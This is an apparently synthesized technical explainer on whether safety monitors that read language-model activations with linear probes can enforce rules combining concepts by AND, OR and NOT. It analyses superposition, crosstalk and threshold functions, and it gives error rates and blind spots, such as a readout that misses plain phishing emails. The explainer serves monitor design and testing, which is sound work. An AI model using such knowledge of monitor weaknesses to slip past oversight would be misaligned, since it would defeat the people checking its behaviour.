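# Can Safety Rules over Conjunctions and Negations of Concepts Be Implemented Linearly?

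## What is a safety rule over concepts, and what does it mean to read one linearly?

A safety rule over concepts is a logical condition for when a monitor should raise an alarm about a language model. It uses AND, OR and NOT to combine concepts, which are properties of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as "making a threat". For example, a rule might raise an alarm if the model's output contains a threat AND a request for payment, but NOT if the output is fiction. To check such a rule, a monitor can use the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and generates text, instead of searching the text for keywords. The method that takes the least compute is a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of those numbers with one threshold. Whether a linear readout can enforce a given rule depends on the rule's logic and on how those numbers represent the concepts.

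*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines 23 concepts, including threats and payment tools, for a monitor that applies rules to a model's internal states. A monitor's owner will soon want clauses like the exception for fiction, because crime novels are full of threats and ransom notes. Rozenfeld and colleagues also warn that a detector trained on a broad "untruthfulness" dataset may flag ordinary storytelling.

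### Activations as sums of concept directions

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it holds a vector of D numbers, the activation. D usually runs to several thousand. A concept is a yes-or-no property, so write xᵢ = 1 when concept i is present and xᵢ = 0 when it is absent. With m concepts in all, the additive model of activations is

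a = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₘvₘ

where vᵢ, the concept direction, is the vector that the presence of concept i adds. A message that threatens someone and asks for money has the activation v_threat + v_payment, plus the directions of whatever else is going on. If a villain in a short story delivers the message, v_fiction joins the sum. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, work with this form and assume that at most s concepts are active at once, with s much smaller than m. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call it a "bag of features" ("feature" being the field's usual word for a concept) and present it as an idealised setting.

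A linear readout, also called a linear probe, has a weight vector w and a threshold θ, and it fires when w·a > θ. Under the additive model, the score w·a is the sum of w·vᵢ over the active concepts, so each active concept adds a fixed number of points regardless of which others are present. The designer of the readout can choose only how many points each concept is worth and where the threshold lies.

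A single direction and a threshold can implement the rule about threats, at least in theory. Suppose the three concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and take w = v_threat + v_payment − v_fiction with a threshold of 1.5. A threatening demand for money scores 2 and is flagged. The same demand inside a story scores 1, as does a threat with no mention of money, so neither is flagged.

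### Superposition and crosstalk

A D-dimensional space has at most D mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly needs to represent many more than D concepts. Superposition gets around this limit by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly, so the model can store more concepts than it has dimensions.

If concepts are directions on a map, the threat direction might point due east, (1, 0), and the payment direction almost due north but slightly east, (0.2, 0.98). A monitor that reads "threat" from the east coordinate gets 1 for a threat alone, 0.2 for a payment request alone, 1.2 for both and 0 for neither. The extra 0.2 is crosstalk, or interference, which is an error in one concept's reading caused by overlap with another active concept. A threshold of 0.5 still sorts all four cases correctly. But if five harmless concepts each lean east by 0.2 and all are active,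 the reading reaches 1 with no threat present. The typical size of such errors determines how complicated a rule can be.

With only two concepts, the problem can be fixed completely. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector that represents a concept from the vector that probes for it, which can point in a different direction. A probe with weights (1, −0.204) is perpendicular to the payment direction, so it gives exactly 1 for a threat and exactly 0 for a payment request. This cannot work for every concept at once when the number of concepts m exceeds the dimension D, because a D-dimensional space has at most D linearly independent directions.

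The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three concepts in two dimensions. Each concept has a unit vector in the plane, and the vectors are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. Each concept is read along its own direction with a threshold of 0.25. If one concept is active, it scores 1 and the others score −½. If two are active, each of them scores ½ and the absent one scores −1. These readings are all correct. But if all three are active, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for a text with none of the three, so no detector of any kind can tell those two texts apart. Superposition works as long as few concepts are active together.

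### The logical connectives

The rules discussed below use four operations on concepts A and B, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| A | B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR means "exactly one of the two" and is useful in monitoring. For example, if an agent should log every payment it makes, a payment without a log entry is a problem, and so is a log entry without a payment. The rule about threats is threat AND payment AND NOT fiction. Its k = 3 concepts can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the rule fires on one of them.

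### Three ways to implement a rule

One option is a whole-rule readout. The designer collects activations from texts on which the rule should fire and texts on which it should not, then fits a single weight vector and threshold to separate them. An ideal fit for the threat rule would find the weights worked out above. The readout compares one total score with the threshold, without a separate step to detect whether a threat is present.

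Alternatively, the monitor can keep one readout per concept, turn each score into a 0 or a 1 with its own threshold, and then evaluate the Boolean formula on those values. Rule-based monitors such as GAVEL work this way, and they can pool detections over many tokens, so the threat and the demand for money can be paragraphs apart. Given correct 0s and 1s, this method can implement any Boolean formula. It is not linear, even if each concept's readout is, because it applies k separate thresholds before the final decision.

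The remaining possibility is that the model has already computed the combination. Neural networks contain nonlinear units, commonly ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hänni and colleagues point out that ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁ AND x₂. The sum inside is −1, 0 or 1 when neither, one or both of the concepts are present, so the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If the network writes that output into a later activation along a separate direction, a monitor can read "threat together with payment" as a single concept, with one weighted sum.

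Only the whole-rule readout over separate concept directions is strictly linear. A monitor can read a precomputed combination linearly because the model already performed the nonlinear computation.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives direct evidence that ordinary probes depend on such earlier computation. It traces which internal components contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's next word. Ablating (switching off) the components that served only the probe substantially lowered the concept score for most concepts. Ablating those that served only the next word changed the generated token in 100% of cases (92% in the reasoning category) but barely changed the concept score. These experiments tested single concepts, not combinations, but the mechanism would be the same.

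A whole-rule readout that performs well on a real model is therefore hard to interpret. The fit may have added up separate concept directions, or it may have found a single direction where the model already computes the rule, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. They should behave differently on new rules, because adding up directions works for any concepts the model represents, while the second kind of direction exists only for combinations the model learned to compute.

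### Stored linearly, readable linearly

People often use "linear" for two different properties, which Garg and colleagues separate. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept directions, as in the additive model. Linear accessibility means that for each concept, some weight vector recovers its value from the activation, up to a small error. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines a representation as linear if concepts combine by adding their vectors and a stronger concept has a longer vector. It treats being "almost linearly readable" as a possible further criterion that may belong to some other property.

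A linear representation can't always be read accurately with a linear estimate, even in one dimension. Shi and colleagues store two independent concepts linearly in a single number, x₁ − x₂. The best linear estimate of x₁ accounts for only half of its variance, however rare the concepts are. A ReLU recovers x₁ except when both concepts are active, which almost never happens if both are rare. A poor score for a linear estimate is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing. Linear access also requires more dimensions. According to Garg and colleagues, D must grow nearly with the square of s to guarantee linear access, whereas growth roughly proportional to s is enough for nonlinear decoding.

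For rules, it matters more which of two standards a linear reading must meet. A concept is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every positive case a higher score than every negative case, however small the margin. It is ε-linearly represented if some weight vector, with a constant offset, gives a score within ε of the true value, 0 or 1, on every input. Hänni and colleagues introduced the stricter second standard because separable concepts do not reliably combine.

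A made-up example shows why. Suppose the threat score ranges from −10 to 0.49 when there is no threat and from 0.51 to 10 when there is one, and the payment score behaves the same way. A threshold of 0.5 separates each concept perfectly. Adding the scores doesn't reliably detect threat AND payment, because a blatant threat with no payment request can total 10.49, while a faint threat with a faint request can total only 1.02. Unequal weights don't help either. The score pairs (10, 0.49) and (0.49, 10) are both negative cases, but their midpoint, (5.245, 5.245), is a positive one, and no straight line can have two points on one side and their midpoint on the other. With ε = 0.1, adding the scores works, because one concept alone totals at most 1.2 and both together total at least 1.8, so a threshold of 1.5 divides them. Hänni and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for some merely separable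 concepts, the AND and the OR can remain inseparable even after another layer of the network has processed the activation.

So a rule over concepts may not be linearly readable even when each concept's own probe is highly accurate, because readability also depends on the spread of the scores, which accuracy does not measure.

### Why monitors use linear readouts

The main reason is that probes take little compute. The monitored model produces its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving in compute at about six orders of magnitude compared with monitoring by another language model. A linear probe is also small. The one in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377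 parameters, one weight for each entry of the activation plus an offset, while the language models it is compared with have billions.

A linear probe has few parameters, so it needs little training data. McKenzie and colleagues compared several ways of pooling a probe's scores over a text and found that the plain average, which keeps the score linear, worked best when training data were scarce. As few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved results. But their best probe was less accurate than the best language-model monitor, catching 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the monitor. They recommend probes as a first filter. Google has put probes into production for Gemini, although the designs that Kramár and colleagues found best pass the activation through a small neural network first and so are not strictly linear.

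Linear readouts are also easy to inspect when the concept directions are known. Anyone can then compute w·v_fiction and check that fiction lowers the score, as the rule requires. Without those directions, a readout of the whole rule gives only a score, with no reason for it. Rozenfeld and colleagues raise this objection to detectors trained on broad categories of misuse, as part of their argument for detecting concepts separately.

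### Vector symbolic architectures

Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) worked out the mathematics of adding up many overlapping vectors before language models existed. A VSA represents each symbol by a random high-dimensional vector. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) analyses several versions, including a common one in which every entry of a symbol's vector is +1 or −1 at random. In that version, bundling adds vectors entry by entry to represent a set, and the sum stays similar to each member. Binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry to tie symbols together, for instance a role to the person who fills it, and the product is nearly orthogonal to both. The dot product of a symbol's vector with a bundle tests whether the symbol belongs to it, which is exactly a linear readout of the additive model with random vectors as concept directions.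 This works because random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. At D = 4,096, the cosine similarity between two of them is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. Bounds on how large a bundle can grow before membership tests fail therefore give estimates of how many concepts an activation can hold.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) takes the analogy further and interprets the internals of transformers, the networks behind current language models, as an approximate VSA. This is one way to read the architecture, and trained models only partly satisfy the assumptions behind the estimates borrowed from VSAs.

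Treating concepts as either 0 or 1 is a simplifying assumption, because threats come in degrees and some properties are not on-off at all. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular representations in language models and showed that moving a model's internal state along the circle changes its output predictably. A single direction with a threshold describes such a property only crudely.

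Random directions and independent concepts are also assumptions, and the evidence against them is stronger. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Related words ended up with related directions. The months, for example, formed a circle. The overlaps also helped with reconstruction. "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words made the reconstruction of "Beatles" better than it would have been in isolation. Crosstalk between concepts that tend to occur together can therefore be evidence rather than noise.

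Linear reading can still work when concept directions cluster. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which all the concept directions are nearly parallel and linear readouts still succeed, because each readout is almost perpendicular to every concept direction except its own. But clustering undermines the error estimate that assumes random directions, and that estimate may fail on the very inputs a monitor is meant to catch. Prieto and colleagues note that the helpful alignment weakens when concepts occur together in ways the training data did not show, and a threat in the middle of a friendly customer-service exchange is probably such a case.

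## Which rules can one weighted sum decide when every concept is read perfectly?

Suppose there is no crosstalk, so for each concept i, some weight vector rᵢ gives exactly 1 when the concept is present and exactly 0 when it is absent. A designer who wants concept i to be worth cᵢ points can add the vectors cᵢrᵢ into a single vector w, which gives the score w·a = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ. Every choice of points therefore has a corresponding direction, and every direction gives each concept a fixed number of points, so neither D nor the layout of the concept directions matters under this assumption. A linear readout can decide a rule exactly when some choice of points and a threshold gives the right answer on every row of the rule's truth table. Mathematicians call a Boolean function with this property a threshold function. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*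 (Anthony, 2026) lists "halfspace" and "linearly separable Boolean function" as other names.

### Rules that work

Most simple rules are threshold functions. Each letter below is 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Fires when | Scores that should fire | Scores that should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | a + b > 1.5 | 2 | 0 (neither), 1 (only one) |
| a OR b | a + b > 0.5 | 1 (only one), 2 (both) | 0 |
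| NOT a | −a > −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| a AND NOT b | a − b > 0.5 | 1 | 0 (neither), −1 (b alone), 0 (both) |
| a AND (b OR c OR d) | 3a + b + c + d > 3.5 | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The last rule might be threat AND (card number OR bank transfer OR gift card). Giving the threat a weight of 3 and each form of payment a weight of 1 separates all 16 input combinations correctly. The score is at most 3 without the threat, exactly 3 with the threat alone, and at least 4 with the threat and any form of payment. Equal weights would fail because the three forms of payment together would outscore a threat with one of them.

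Negating some of a rule's concepts doesn't change whether one weighted sum can decide the rule. NOT x is 1 − x, so a designer can negate a concept by flipping the sign of its points and shifting the threshold.

The method extends to any rule that a designer can build by attaching one new concept at a time with AND or OR. If the rule so far fires at T points or more, and its concepts are worth S points in total, then attaching "OR x" gives x T points, so that x can fire the rule alone. Attaching "AND x" gives x S − T + 1 points and raises the threshold to S + 1, which the other concepts can't reach without x. Starting from d OR e at one point each, this turns a AND (b OR (c AND (d OR e))) into 5a + 3b + 2c + d + e ≥ 8. Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018), in *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions*, call these nested formulas. When ANDs and ORs alternate, the points follow the Fibonacci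 sequence. The outermost of ten concepts is then worth 55 points, while the gap between firing and not firing is still one point, which is harmless as long as the readings are perfect.

Nested rules are also easy to test. If a tester already knows that a monitor applies some threshold function to k concepts, they can identify the function from a few well-chosen inputs. Every threshold function requires at least k + 1 inputs, and Anthony shows that the average is at most 2k. Lozin and colleagues show that nested rules that depend on all their concepts require exactly k + 1. The rule threat AND payment AND NOT fiction therefore needs four test cases instead of eight. The monitor must fire on a threatening demand for money and stop firing when the tester removes the threat, removes the payment, or adds the fiction. Those four results fix the sign of every weight. The other four combinations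 each score below one that has already failed to fire, so the monitor won't fire on them either.

### Why XOR has no weights

One weighted sum cannot implement the monitor that looks for a payment without a log entry or a log entry without a payment. Let a payment add p points and a log entry add q points, and let the monitor fire when the score exceeds θ. Either one alone must trigger it, so p > θ and q > θ, which gives p + q > 2θ. The monitor must not fire when neither is present, so 0 ≤ θ, or when both are present, so p + q ≤ θ. Adding these last two inequalities gives p + q ≤ 2θ, a contradiction. More training data or more dimensions don't help as long as the activation holds only the sum of the two concept directions. A network can still implement the rule by computing the XOR in its hidden units and storing the result along a separate direction.

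Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) made XOR the standard example of what a weighted sum can't do. A perceptron is an early learning machine that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Minsky and Papert studied parity, which extends XOR to many inputs and is true when an odd number of them are on. They allowed the weighted sum to include arbitrary detectors, each depending on a limited number of inputs, and proved that for parity of k inputs at least one detector must depend on all k.

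Adding a second threshold to the same weighted sum is enough nonlinearity to compute XOR. The sum a + b is 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 or 2 otherwise, so a monitor can fire when 0.5 < a + b < 1.5. *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* (2018) classifies Boolean functions by the number of intervals they need along a direction. If a direction gives all eight combinations of three inputs different scores, a single threshold along it produces only 14 of the 256 possible functions, and 140 need three or four thresholds.

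### Why a list of linear rules is usually not linear

XOR rules are fairly unusual in safety monitors. A more common problem comes from having several rules. A monitor usually raises an alarm if any rule on its list fires, so the list is one formula with OR between the rules.

Suppose the list has two rules: threat AND payment request, to catch extortion, and impersonation AND password request, to catch phishing. A weighted sum can decide either rule on its own. The list should flag an extortion note, which contains a threat and a payment request, and a phishing email, which contains impersonation and a password request. It should not flag a comedian's impression of a gangster, which contains a threat and impersonation, or an ordinary checkout page, which contains a payment request and a password request.

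The extortion note and the phishing email together contain each of the four concepts once, and so do the comedian's sketch and the checkout page. The two pairs therefore have the same total score for any choice of weights. But the extortion note and the phishing email must each score above θ, so their total must be more than 2θ. The sketch and the checkout page must each score at most θ, so their total must be at most 2θ. No weights can therefore implement (a AND b) OR (c AND d), although neither of the two rules it joins contains anything like an XOR.

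The best linear approximation, 2a + 2b + c + d > 3.5, gets 15 of the 16 combinations right. It fails on impersonation with a password request and nothing else, so it misses every plain phishing email. An accuracy figure averaged over all combinations would obscure this failure.

A linear readout does worse as the list of rules grows. Suppose there are M rules of two concepts each, with no concept in common. If a readout catches two of these rules on texts that contain only the rule's two concepts, the same argument shows that it also fires on some mixed pair, with one concept from each rule. A readout with no false alarms on mixed pairs can therefore catch at most one of the M rules on texts that contain only that rule's concepts. A readout that catches all M must fire on at least half of the mixed pairs, which for 20 rules means at least 380 of 760.

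Some lists remain linear. Two rules without negations can share a readout exactly when at least one of them has no more than one concept that the other lacks. For example, threat AND card number can share a readout with threat AND bank transfer, because the two combine into threat AND (card number OR bank transfer), which is nested. If each rule has two or more concepts that the other lacks, the four-text argument applies, with any shared concepts present in all four texts. In a longer list, other rules can remove the conflict. The rules a AND b and c AND d conflict in two ways, because they should not fire on the pair of texts with only a and c and only b and d, or on the pair with only a and d and only b and c. To remove the conflict, other rules in the list must fire on at least one text in each pair. For example, the list of all six pairs from a, b, c and d is equivalent to "at least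 two of the four", which is a + b + c + d > 1.5.

Lists of alternatives inside a single rule cause the same problem. No weights can implement the natural-seeming rule (threat OR blackmail) AND (card number OR gift card). It should fire on threat plus card number and on blackmail plus gift card, but not on threat plus blackmail or on card number plus gift card. The weights of the two pairs that should fire again add up to the same total as those of the two that should not. One remedy is to train a single probe for "threat or blackmail", so that the rule has one concept on that side and becomes nested.

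For a list of M rules, the usual remedy is to give each rule its own weighted sum and threshold, and raise an alarm if any sum crosses its threshold. This readout is nonlinear but takes little computation, with M weighted sums instead of one.

These proofs assume that the combinations of concepts they rely on occur, but a readout only has to be right on the texts it is given. If no text mixed concepts from the two rules, a + b + c + d > 1.5 would work. Likewise, XOR reduces to OR for two concepts that never appear together. However, checkout pages that ask for a password are common, and a monitor that flags all of them is useless.

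### A general test

The proofs for XOR and for the two rules each use two equally long lists of inputs with the same sum, where the rule should fire on every input in one list and on none in the other. A rule is summable if two such lists exist, each with at least two inputs and with repeats allowed. A theorem from the early 1960s states that a Boolean function is a threshold function exactly when it is not summable. Anthony credits the theorem to Calvin Elgot, and *Linear separation of connected dominating sets in graphs* (2016) credits it to C. K. Chow as well.

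The argument above proves one half of the theorem. Lists with equal sums have equal total scores, so no threshold can separate the firing inputs in one from the non-firing inputs in the other. For the other half, suppose that no hyperplane separates the firing inputs from the rest. Then some weighted average of firing inputs equals some weighted average of non-firing ones. Since every input is a vector of 0s and 1s, the weights can be chosen to be fractions. Multiplying by a common denominator turns the averages into two lists of equal length with the same sum.

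If two inputs that satisfy a rule have the same concept-by-concept totals as two inputs that don't, no linear readout can implement the rule, however many concepts it has. Anthony uses such a coincidence to show that a family of formulas is not linear. The formulas have seven or more variables, but four inputs are enough for each. The absence of such a coincidence doesn't prove that a rule is linear. *A complete classification of equational classes of threshold functions included in clones* (2013) shows that, for any fixed limit on the number of inputs compared, some functions have no coincidence within that limit and still can't be decided by one weighted sum.

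A designer can determine whether one weighted sum can decide a particular rule by writing one inequality for each row of the rule's truth table and giving them to a linear-programming solver. The unknowns are the k weights and the threshold. A rule with ten concepts has 1,024 rows, which is a small problem. For much larger rules the table becomes too long, but *Linear separation of connected dominating sets in graphs* cites a polynomial-time algorithm for rules without negations, if the designer can list all the minimal combinations of concepts that make the rule fire.

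When each concept appears only once in a rule's formula, you can tell whether the rule is linear without any calculation. Lozin and colleagues prove that such a rule is linear exactly when it is equivalent to a nested formula. If it isn't linear, you can always reduce it to one of two forms by fixing some of its concepts as present or absent: (a AND b) OR (c AND d), or (a OR b) AND (c OR d), where any of the concepts may be negated.

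Lozin and colleagues also point out that (a OR b) AND (c OR d) has the same summary counts as a different rule, (a OR c) AND (b OR d). Both fire on 9 of the 16 combinations, and in both each concept is present in 6 of those 9. A common way to make a probe is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. If all 16 combinations are equally frequent, those averages depend only on the counts, so this method produces the same direction for both rules. Chow proved that a threshold function, by contrast, shares its counts with no other Boolean function.

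### How many rules are linear?

The proportion of Boolean functions that are threshold functions falls quickly with the number of inputs.

| Concepts in the rule (k) | Boolean functions | Threshold functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

With two inputs, one weighted sum can decide every rule except XOR and its negation, "both or neither". The other totals are easy to check with a formula in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The formula starts with the number of negation-free threshold functions that depend on all of their inputs: two constants ("always" and "never"), one function of a single input, two of two inputs (AND and OR) and nine of three. Those nine are "all three", "at least one", "at least two", three versions of a AND (b OR c), and three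 versions of a OR (b AND c). The formula then multiplies each number by the number of ways to choose the inputs and by two for each input, since each can be negated or not. For three concepts this gives 2 + 6 + 24 + 72 = 104. *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning* gives 102, which is the same count without the two constants.

For four concepts the sum is 2 + 8 + 48 + 288 + 1,536 = 1,882. The last term comes from the 96 negation-free threshold functions that depend on all four concepts. There are 114 negation-free functions that depend on all four, so 18 are not linear. Three of these are versions of (a AND b) OR (c AND d), and three are versions of (a OR b) AND (c OR d). The other twelve are versions of (a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (c AND d), a chain in which each pair shares a concept with the next. The four inputs from the extortion and phishing example show that none of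 the 18 is linear.

These counts interested engineers who wanted to build circuits from threshold elements. By 1970 Saburo Muroga, Teiichi Tsuboi and Charles Baugh had counted the threshold functions of eight inputs, of which there are about 17.6 trillion. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (Irmatov, 2020) derives an approximate count for large k, which is twice the number of ways to choose k items from 2ᵏ − 1. The logarithm of this count grows like k², while the logarithm of the number of all Boolean functions grows like 2ᵏ. With ten concepts, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions are threshold functions.

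The table covers truth tables filled in at random, which is not how people write rules, so it doesn't show that almost no ten-concept safety rule is linear. A conjunction of ten concepts, for example, is always linear, even if some of them are negated. A rule's structure predicts whether it is linear much better than its length does. The most useful sign of a nonlinear rule is two or more separate groups of concepts, as in a list of unrelated rules.

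### When the readings are not exactly 0 or 1

A linear probe can read the AND and OR of two concepts when their readings are exactly 0 and 1, as in the table of weights above. This can fail when each concept is only linearly separable, as in the earlier example of faint and blatant threats. Interpretability researchers often assume that a linear probe can read the AND and OR of any two concepts that a model represents linearly, but "linearly" often means only that each concept is linearly separable.

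Four texts are enough to cause a failure. Suppose two probes each use a threshold of 0:

| Text | First reading | Second reading | Should a AND b fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts, faintly | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| First concept only | 1 | −0.01 | No |
| Second concept only | −0.01 | 1 | No |
| Neither concept | −1 | −1 | No |

Each probe classifies all four texts correctly. Give the readings weights u and v, and let t = u + v. The first text must fire, so 0.01t > θ. The scores of the two texts with only one concept add up to 0.99t, and neither score may exceed θ, so 0.495t ≤ θ. Both inequalities can hold only if t is negative. The text with neither concept then has a positive score, −t, while θ is negative because it is below 0.01t. That text therefore fires when it should not, so no weights work. Geometrically, the first text's point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three.

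A hidden layer solves this example. The smaller of the two readings is 0.01 for the first text and negative for the others, and a few ReLUs can compute it. The stronger result mentioned earlier, Theorem 9 of Hänni and colleagues, is that for some pairs of separable concepts no ReLU layer of any width helps, but the example in their proof sketch doesn't establish this. It uses all points of a square, with one concept present when x₁ > 0 and the other when x₂ > 0. The smaller of x₁ and x₂ is positive exactly when both concepts are present, and it equals ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so three ReLUs are enough. Their argument that a layer's output can't change steeply enough near the boundary rules out a fixed margin but not separation.

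The theorem becomes correct if the second concept is present when x₂ ≥ 0, so that it includes its boundary while the first concept excludes its own. Suppose some weighted sum g of the layer's outputs scores every point with both concepts higher than every point that lacks at least one. The point (0.5, 0) has both concepts, but points just below it lack the second. Those points score less than g(t, 0) for every positive t, since (t, 0) has both concepts. Because g is continuous, g(0.5, 0) is therefore at most g(t, 0). Letting t approach 0 shows that g(0.5, 0) is also at most g(0, 0). But (0, 0) lacks the first concept, so it must score strictly less than (0.5, 0), which is a contradiction. A similar argument works for OR.

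This result depends on infinitely many points arbitrarily close to the boundary. For a finite set of texts with distinct readings, a wide enough layer can always separate the positive texts from the negative. But the margin may be tiny, so a detector that fits the training texts can fail on slightly different ones.

Theorem 10 of Hänni and colleagues shows that the AND and the OR of two ε-linearly represented concepts can also be read linearly, but the constants in the printed sketch need correcting. For AND, the sketch adds the two readings and subtracts 3/4. This leaves 1/4 when only one concept is present, so a detector that fires above zero would fire wrongly. The constants, 3/4 for AND and 1/4 for OR, would be suitable if the two readings were averaged instead of added.

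Thresholding the sum decides both AND and OR without a hidden layer whenever ε ≤ 1/4. For AND, the sum is below 1 + 2ε when at most one concept is present and above 2 − 2ε when both are, so a threshold of 3/2 separates the cases. For OR, the sum is below 2ε when neither concept is present and above 1 − 2ε when at least one is, so a threshold of 1/2 works.

Even with perfect readings, a weighted sum can decide an AND but cannot reproduce its 0/1 value. For any weighted sum with a constant offset, the scores for "neither" and "both" add to the same total as the scores for "only a" and "only b". The true values of the AND add to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The four errors must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The best choice, (a + b)/2 − 1/4, is off by exactly 1/4 on every input. Hänni and colleagues note that a wider ReLU layer can do better,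 representing the AND and the OR with the same error ε as the original concepts.

An error of 1/4 is harmless if the next step is a threshold, but not if it is another sum. Suppose we combine two rules by adding the best linear score for threat (a) AND payment (b) to the one for impersonation (c) AND password request (d). The total is (a + b + c + d)/2 − 1/2, which equals 1/2 for the extortion note, the phishing email, the comedian's sketch and the checkout page. Applying a threshold to each AND score before adding would separate the first two, which each satisfy one of the rules, from the last two, which satisfy neither.

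## How much crosstalk can a combined rule tolerate?

When concept directions overlap, crosstalk makes each reading differ slightly from 0 or 1, and a readout that adds several readings also adds their errors. The gap between sums that should trigger the rule and sums that shouldn't doesn't grow with these errors, so longer rules fail more often. The size of this effect is easy to calculate when the concept directions are random. Giving each concept its own threshold can be thousands of times more reliable than using one weighted sum, even for an AND, which a weighted sum decides perfectly without crosstalk.

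### The error in one reading

Suppose each entry of every concept direction is +1 or −1 at random, as in the common VSA described earlier. The reading of concept i is rᵢ = vᵢ·a/D. The dot product of vᵢ with itself is D, so concept i contributes exactly 1 to its own reading when it is active. Every other active concept j adds crosstalk of vᵢ·vⱼ/D.

The dot product vᵢ·vⱼ is a sum of D random +1s and −1s, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is √D. Dividing by D leaves 1/√D, or 1/64 when D = 4,096. The variances of independent errors add, so s active concepts together produce crosstalk with a standard deviation of √(s/D). With s = 50 this is about 0.11. (A concept that is present receives crosstalk from only the s − 1 others, which makes almost no difference here.)

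Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, place the threshold halfway between absent and present, which is 0.5 on this scale. An error therefore requires crosstalk of more than 0.5 in the wrong direction, or about 4.5 standard deviations. A sum of many small independent contributions closely follows a normal distribution, and a normally distributed value falls that far from the mean in one direction about three times in a million.

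Simulations support the normal approximation, although it could be poor this far from the mean. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) ran 40,000 trials for each combination of settings, with 2 to 24 active concepts out of 512 to 4,096, and 64 to 512 dimensions. The approximation matched the simulated failure rate more closely as failures became rarer.

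### Adding readings

To implement a k-way AND with one direction, a designer adds the k readings and sets the threshold at k − ½. The hardest texts are those with all k concepts, which score k on average, and near misses with all but one, which score k − 1. Either kind is only half a point from the threshold. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about √(ks/D), so the margin, measured in standard deviations of noise, is

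½√(D/(ks))

The table gives the results for D = 4,096 and s = 50. The error is the chance of missing a text with all k concepts, which is about the same as the chance of firing on a near miss. The last column is for a monitor that thresholds each reading and then combines the results.

| Concepts in the rule (k) | Noise in the sum | Margin in standard deviations | Error if readings are added | Error if each reading has its own threshold, at most |
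|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.07% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 2.3 | 1.2% | 0.0012% |
| 8 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 5.5% | 0.0024% |

The formula slightly underestimates the error for long rules. If a threat and a payment request are both active, their overlap adds the same error to both readings. Adding the same error twice quadruples the variance, whereas adding two independent errors only doubles it. Including this effect raises the eight-way error from 5.5% to between 6% and 7%.

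Negated concepts add as much noise as the others. For threat AND payment AND NOT fiction, the score is r_threat + r_payment − r_fiction. Subtracting the fiction reading flips the sign of its crosstalk but doesn't change its typical size, because crosstalk is equally likely to be positive or negative. The rule has k = 3, a margin of 2.6 standard deviations and an error of about 0.45%.

If the concepts have unequal weights c₁, …, cₖ, the noise is √((c₁² + … + cₖ²)s/D), so large weights add a lot of noise. The nested rule a AND (b OR c OR d) needs weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 12. Its error is almost 10%, compared with 1.2% for a four-way AND. For the nested rule whose ten weights follow the Fibonacci sequence up to 55, the squares add up to 4,895, so the noise is 7.7 points, while the margin is still half a point. This readout would be perfect without crosstalk, but with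 crosstalk it is wrong 47% of the time on its hardest texts.

An OR has the same margin as an AND, but its false alarms occur on much more common texts. An eight-way AND's false alarms come almost entirely from texts with exactly seven of its concepts, because with six or fewer the score would have to be at least 1.5 points too high. An eight-way OR with a threshold of ½ can fire wrongly only on texts with none of the eight concepts, but that is nearly all text. A single direction for "any of these eight kinds of threat" would therefore fire on about 5.5% of ordinary tokens.

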